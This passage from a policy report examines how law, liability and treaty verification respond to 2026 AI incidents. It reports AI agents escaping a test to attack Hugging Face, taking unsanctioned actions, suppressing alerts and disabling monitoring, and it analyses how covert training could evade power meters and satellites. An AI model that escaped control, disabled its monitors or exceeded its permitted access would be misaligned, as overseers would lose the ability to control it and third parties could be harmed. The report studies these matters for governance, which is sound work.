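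About 700 agents took part in the incident over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets, and nobody was hurt. In other incidents, Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during tests. Schwab and colleagues also note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten test runs.

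OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but American law may not have required it to. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm such as death or injury. The break-in could therefore count only as the fourth kind, deception of the developer. That deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

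Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met all of these conditions. One was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to tempt the agents into attacking a real company. It was less clear that the agents had deceived anyone, since they may just have used every available means to finish the task. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to show, because the attack did little damage. A company therefore has to know how serious an incident was before it is required to report it, although the purpose of reporting is to find that out.

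They were writing in July, and some later incidents fit the definition better. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). An agent that switches off its monitors is much closer to the deception the law describes. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires companies to report near misses, or to add up related incidents that are each too small to count, according to a comparison by Gomez and others that Schwab and colleagues cite.

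California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, although it had told the public about only 27 cases (Xinhua). The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

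Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. Both are much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be only $400,000, but it might count violations differently and reach a far larger sum.

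Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. That order would matter more than the money because it could turn precautions that SB 53 leaves to the company into legal obligations. But it might take years to obtain, and it would bind only OpenAI.

The European Commission has stronger powers and has used them cautiously. In late August it confirmed that it had sent formal requests for information to developers of the most advanced models. The Chinese business site Huxiu put the number at more than 30 in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Among other things, the office asked whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. On 9 October the Commission convened its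 scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, a spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. By then, almost five months had passed since the break-in.

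### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The Commission may not have authority over the two companies' incidents, which happened during testing. Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service, and Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research.

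The Act applies most clearly to a model that a company later sells in the EU. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risk throughout the model's life, including before it goes on sale. But during training, a regulator cannot always know whether the company will release the model.

A model that only the company's staff use is harder to classify. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives arguments on both sides. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service "for own use in the Union", which sounds like internal use. According to its preamble, general-purpose models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But the article that defines the Act's scope mentions internal use only for AI systems. For general-purpose models, the components that systems are built around, it mentions only placing them on the market.

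Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably applies once staff start using a model, unless the model's only purpose is scientific research, and that it arguably doesn't cover tests before then. On this reading, the Commission would have a stronger case over a model already in use inside OpenAI than over one the company was testing for the first time. The distinction could matter because, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI itself reports that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

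Andrš argues that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house are exempt. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, go further and think OpenAI had a duty to report the July incident, although future incidents might escape the rule. (Herbosch is a member of the Commission's scientific panel.) OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the break-ins as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

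Even on the broad reading, a company that used a model only in California, and never sold it or used its output in Europe, would have a strong argument that the Act does not apply. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August, after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI might object to a fine for what it did in July.

The exemption makes sense for a university experiment that affects nobody else, but is poorly suited to agents that attack other people's computers. A model may also be at its most dangerous before release, when its developer has removed the safeguards to see what it can do. California's law is clearer because it expressly covers internal use, though it mostly requires plans and summaries.

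### How the US government took two models offline

The US government, which has no AI safety law, took the fastest official action of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. From that date, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreigner access to them anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all users.

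The department used a provision in Part 744 of the US export regulations that lets officials tell a company that a particular transaction needs a licence. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains why this was legally doubtful. Export law normally covers sending goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a model answers a foreigner's question. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the move an unprecedented use of these laws.

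Two weeks after the restrictions began, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again, having decided that Anthropic had appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining limits on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

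The episode shows that governments can act quickly against a model. It also shows why a power written for another purpose is a poor substitute for a safety law. Commerce published no standard that Anthropic had failed or could try to meet. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A government could use the same power to punish a company it disliked, the danger Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

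The order would not have prevented the July break-in either. It restricted who could use a model, but the agents at OpenAI escaped from the company's own test. An export rule of this kind would not have stopped OpenAI from running that test if only American staff had access to the model.

No government ordered the other halts of 2026. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training in August. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Scribner notes that Anthropic also paused some work and that both companies resumed after adding safeguards. These pauses were probably more useful than anything regulators did, because they affected models still in development. But the companies decided when the danger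 had passed, and a competitor in the same position was free to carry on.

### Why liability and insurance fail at the tail

Liability can cover conduct that regulators didn't foresee, which makes it attractive for a new technology. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it should spend money on precautions until further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent. This works only if the company can pay. At $13 million for each life, a company worth $1 trillion could compensate for about 77,000 deaths before it went bankrupt. A disaster that killed a million people would cost the company's owners no more than one that killed 77,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them no extra reason to prevent the larger one.

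Human extinction would leave nobody to sue and no money to pay damages. A developer who considers only legal costs would therefore have no reason to take that outcome into account.

Compulsory insurance helps with smaller disasters. An insurer has to pay for accidents that would bankrupt its customer, so it has a reason to inspect laboratories and charge careless ones more. But insurers have limited assets too. American nuclear operators' insurance and a common fund they contribute to together cover about $16 billion per accident, and the law caps the operators' liability at that level. Insurers also base their prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on.

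The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does limited damage in a way that could easily have ended much worse, the court would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, for the disaster the company risked. The company would then pay for extreme risks while it still existed and someone could still sue.

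A simplified example shows how large the awards would have to be. Suppose that a careless test carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. All American lives together are worth about $4,400 trillion at $13 million each, so the expected loss per test, counting only Americans, is $4.4 billion. Suppose also that one such test in ten causes a smaller accident that leads to a lawsuit. To make the company bear the whole expected loss, the court would have to award

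$4.4 billion / 0.1 = $44 billion

in each of those cases. If the victim had lost $10 million, the punitive damages would be 4,400 times the actual loss.

American courts could not do this under present law. In 2003, in *State Farm v. Campbell*, the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. Most states also require proof of malice or recklessness, not just carelessness, for punitive awards. Weil recognises that the law would have to change, and also favours compulsory insurance for dangerous systems and strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness.

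The proposal also has deeper limits. A judge would have to estimate the chance of extinction, and choosing one in a billion instead of one in a million would cut the award from $44 billion to $44 million. Some dangers may produce no near misses before the first catastrophe. The proposal can increase an award only if a victim sues, and victims may have reasons not to. Huxiu notes that Hugging Face did not publicly seek to hold OpenAI responsible and instead worked with it to repair the damage.

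Weil's idea would still be a useful supplement to regulation. It could discourage recklessness after the first serious accidents, provided that those accidents are survivable and someone sues over them. It could not replace a rule that prevents a catastrophe that comes without warning.

### What scientists asked for in 2024

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other experts published a list of demands in *Science*, under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The 25 experts came from several countries, including China and the United States. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* summarises what they wanted from governments, so their demands can be checked against the law as of December 2026.

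| Demand | Does any law now meet it? |
|---|---|
| Expert oversight bodies that act fast and have far more money | Partly. The EU's AI Office can inspect models, and New York is setting up a specialised office |
| Compulsory, rigorous risk assessment with enforceable consequences | Largely in the EU, which can impose fines. Only partly in California and New York, where companies choose their own methods |
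| Developers must demonstrate that their systems cannot cause harm | Partly in the EU, where they must justify their decisions to the AI Office. None of these laws makes release wait for official approval |
| Stricter rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain abilities | No. Legal thresholds based on training compute take effect automatically, but they do not measure ability |
| Licences to develop exceptionally capable systems | No |
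| Power to halt development in response to worrying abilities | No express power, although the EU and the United States can restrict access to a model |
| Limits on AI's autonomy in important social roles | Partly. The EU will require human oversight of most high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Controls on access, and security that can withstand government hackers | Partly. The EU code requires security measures but does not make protection against government hackers the minimum |

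Funding for oversight has improved less than the table suggests. The scientists compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The EU's AI Office has more power than the American institute had, but Agence Europe reported before enforcement began that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to supervise all the developers of the most advanced models sold in Europe, including companies that employ thousands of people.

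Bengio and the other experts wanted governments to have the power to license and halt exceptionally capable future systems. The absence of these powers would be less worrying if such systems were a long way off, but the experts asked governments to prepare in advance, and a licensing law would be harder to write than California's disclosure law and would meet more opposition.

### Whether disclosure is only the first stage

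Supporters of the present rules reply that it is too early to judge those rules by what they cannot stop. They see disclosure as a way to gather evidence for stricter rules, as Bommasani and colleagues recommended. By early December, the European Commission had been able to enforce its rules for only four months.

The first stage has been somewhat useful. Once a company has published a safety framework, officials can compare its promises with its conduct, and Bonta's case relies partly on doing so. Companies also have less reason to hide incidents from the AI Office than they might fear, because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. States have also started to build on one another's laws. Illinois, according to Huxiu, requires a yearly outside audit, a measure that California's legislators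 dropped from SB 53.

The reply that disclosure prepares the way for stricter rules is weaker where companies may lawfully keep quiet about the most informative failures. The public learned of the July break-in because Hugging Face detected it and both companies chose to disclose it. If the complaint is right, OpenAI left more than 50 other incidents undisclosed until investigators asked.

Arnold and Llerena propose changes that would not require a licensing system. Companies would have to report unexpected behaviour that reveals dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if it hurt nobody and involved no deception. They would also have to report regularly on unreleased models, because requiring reports only after a risk assessment gives companies a reason to avoid assessments. Regulators would have the power to investigate, since present state laws require companies to report little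 more than the date of an incident and a short summary.

These changes would be much less burdensome than a halt, and the events of 2026 are a strong reason to make them. California's yearly review will not produce them by itself, because it covers only the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The legislature would have to widen the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative.

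## Whether limits on AI development can be verified

Present rules mostly rely on what AI companies report about themselves. Rival governments would not accept self-reporting from each other, so a treaty would need outside verification. Inspectors would have to find out where the advanced chips are, what they are computing, and whether researchers elsewhere are still doing forbidden work.

Verification naturally starts with chips, because frontier training takes thousands of them and they use a great deal of power. Better training methods are harder to monitor, because an idea for one can be written in a notebook.

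### How visible a forbidden training run would be

Treaty designers measure hardware in units of Nvidia's H100 chip. During training, one H100 can carry out roughly 10^15 operations a second if it uses low-precision arithmetic and works at half its maximum speed. The time in seconds that a site needs to reach a limit is therefore

time = limit / (number of chips × 10^15).

By this calculation, 1,000 chips would reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Scher and colleagues made the same calculation for sites of various sizes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what such sites look like from outside. The table also includes 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law.

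| H100 chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 100 MW or more | Large buildings, a substation and transmission lines |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
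| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Under 0.02 MW | Nothing unusual |

MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A site with 1,000 H100 chips could break that limit in under two weeks, and satellites would probably not find it. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in four months would take 10,000 of these chips, and a data centre becomes conspicuous at about that size. A strict limit may be safer than a loose one, but it is much harder to verify. Newer chips are faster, so a violator would need fewer of them.

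### Tracking chips from factory to data centre

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make them, and three companies make the special memory they use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology, where each item on the main export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

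Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. No international register of AI chips exists yet, but manufacturers' sales records would be a good start.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the others, leaving about a million missing. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Most missing chips are probably used for ordinary work, but one in a thousand would be enough for the 12-day violation in the table.

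A state could also try to build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider that infeasible for frontier chips today. If tracking worked, no new chips would reach hidden sites, and the hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out.

### Watching from outside

Satellites can observe a country without its permission. In one test, software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Electricity records can also reveal a large, constant load, but an aluminium smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can produce a similar load, and the suspected government may control the records.

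A government that wanted to hide a large data center would be more likely to disguise it on land, underground or inside a disused factory, than to put it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 150 MW, are manageable on the seabed, but maintenance is not. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and technicians cannot easily replace a cable inside a sealed capsule under the sea.

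Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers would find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody was hiding them. They could not rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate uses public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Inspectors and power meters at declared sites

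Once a government has declared a data centre, inspectors can count its chips, install cameras and confirm that chips meant to be off stay off. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, so inspections like these mainly require consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that such access can often make up for verification technology that does not exist yet. For example, inspectors could require slow cables between chips. The site could then still run finished models for customers but could not train new ones, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections.

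Governments will want to keep foreigners out of military and intelligence data centres. MIRI's draft allows less physical access at sensitive sites, which are also where a government would be most likely to put a secret project.

A power meter on the supply cable is less intrusive. During training, all the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving customers does not produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of the training runs that nobody was trying to hide.

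They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only one worked, drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle. The detector missed these runs in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but over a whole day it still caught at least 87% of them. In small-scale tests, this method also took two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

The results are encouraging, but nobody has tried the detector on a real data centre. Its false-alarm rate was one in a thousand, so inspectors checking a thousand compliant sites every day could expect about one false alarm a day. They would need people on site to investigate an alarm before anyone accused a government of cheating.

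### Checking what developers declare

A developer could declare each training run and give inspectors its code, data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the steps on computers they trusted and compare the results. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider this method promising but unfinished. It still needs a way to detect code or data designed to fool the check, and both governments would need a small computing centre that neither could tamper with.

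Repeating a declared run does not reveal an undeclared one on the same chips, so inspectors also need evidence that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting some of this evidence where a data centre's clusters connect to the outside world.

Measuring electricity use gives inspectors only a rough limit on hidden work. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the data and the number format, so an operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the energy saved for hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much work could be hidden this way on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure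 can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% when inspectors could repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions.

If the 5.9% figure held at a site with 10,000 H100s, it would be equivalent to 590 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. The rhythm detector might miss a run this small, because its designers tested it on runs that used most of a site's power.

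### Checks built into chips

Chips could do some of the checking by reporting their location, keeping a record of their work, or shutting down unless they receive a new licence. These features would make inspections less intrusive, and Baker and colleagues think they could eventually give the most detailed view of what chips are doing.

Some of the necessary security features are already common, but they are not strong enough to stop a government that possesses the chips. An owner might also refuse to install the tracking software. Buyers, meanwhile, worry that the manufacturer has built in a way to spy on them or switch their chips off.

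Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop verification mechanisms that could resist a competent state cheating in secret. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, and their best guess was two to five more years. Fitting the new mechanisms to existing chips might take another year or two.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

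A secret project needs researchers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal a site that no satellite has noticed. MIRI's draft would protect those who do from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. It could also pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes. The commission gives them between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff.

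These methods are ready now, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could staff a secret project with a small, loyal team and threaten anyone who spoke out. Lie detectors would help only a little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

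### Why a fixed limit wears out

Even if inspectors could enforce a limit perfectly, it would become less effective as training methods improved. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. By then the chips would fit in a space little bigger than a shipping container, whereas today they need a building with conspicuous cooling towers.

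Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make a treaty's limits obsolete with little warning.

Developers might also spread training over many small sites. MIRI's draft counts linked sites as a single cluster, but no site would look suspicious on its own. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if the slow connections between them did not delay training. At present these connections do delay it, so the draft bans research into overcoming that obstacle.

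More of the improvement in models now comes after their initial training. The draft treaty limits this further training to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s would reach in about 73 days. The draft also lets people keep that many H100s without registering them, so an owner could break the treaty with hardware that inspectors had no duty to look for.

The falling price of using AI does not show how fast training limits should fall. The price drops when chips get cheaper, when software runs more efficiently, or when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may be very cheap to run even though someone first had to train the large one.

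Efficiency gains in running models matter more for controlling models that already exist. As these models need less computing power to run, a hidden site can do more work with the same chips, including AI research.

As training methods improved, treaty designers would lower the limits to compensate and restrict research to slow further improvement. Inspectors would then have to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of verification do. Scher and colleagues warn that if nothing slowed the improvements, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. They think monitoring those computers would be wrong, and doubt it would be possible. They favor restricting research now partly to avoid having to decide whether to monitor them.

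### Policing research

Small experiments are almost impossible to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft would let people keep the computing power of up to 16 H100s without registering it.

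Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Scher suggests checking the code of training runs at registered sites for unfamiliar methods. Someone who had made a discovery in secret could then use it only on secret chips, which would make it much less useful.

Some of the 28 methods Scher lists are familiar, such as search warrants, resident auditors and sting operations. Others would use AI to read a company's code, or the requests people send to its models, and alert a human only if it found something suspicious. The reviewing AI would have to be reliable, and companies would have to prove that it saw everything. Even without these methods, Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the total effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people and investors obey the law.

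The main objection is that these powers are easy to abuse. A government that can read researchers' files and approve their papers before publication could also suppress work it finds politically inconvenient. Scher acknowledges this danger and adds that badly drafted rules could stop harmless research. It is often hard to know in advance whether a result will make AI more capable in general. For instance, a method for training a medical model with less data might work just as well for a chatbot.

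Whistleblower protection carries little of this risk, but software that monitors everything a scientist does at work carries a great deal. Such software would also be least useful against a secret state laboratory, which would never install it. Governments could reasonably begin with whistleblower protection and checks on large training runs, and demand much stronger evidence before monitoring individuals.

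### How much cheating an agreement could survive

Governments could already verify some limits on the largest known data centres, using satellites, sales records and resident inspectors. MIRI's schedule would put every site with more than 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with more than 100 by the hundredth. The first deadline is plausible for sites that nobody is hiding, but the later ones look optimistic because meeting them depends more on records and informants than on what is visible from outside.

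Less intrusive verification will take years of engineering. Power meters need to be tested in real data centres, checks of declared runs need to withstand deliberate deception, and secure chips need to reach the market. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so they would not enforce a limit of 16 chips even if they all worked.

Several imperfect detection methods can together make cheating risky. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. The chance would be lower if the methods tended to fail together, for example because they all relied on the same few people being willing to talk.

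How much cheating is tolerable depends on what the hidden chips could produce. In a year, 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. With today's training methods, that would be enough to train a better model than GPT-4, but probably not one that put the violator ahead of everyone else. A treaty could probably survive a few such sites for now. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform ten times as many operations in a year, which is three times California's threshold for a frontier model. Present verification methods cannot rule out a site of that size.

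The margin would also shrink as training methods improved. A treaty that relied on chip limits alone might therefore stop being verifiable a few years after governments signed it.
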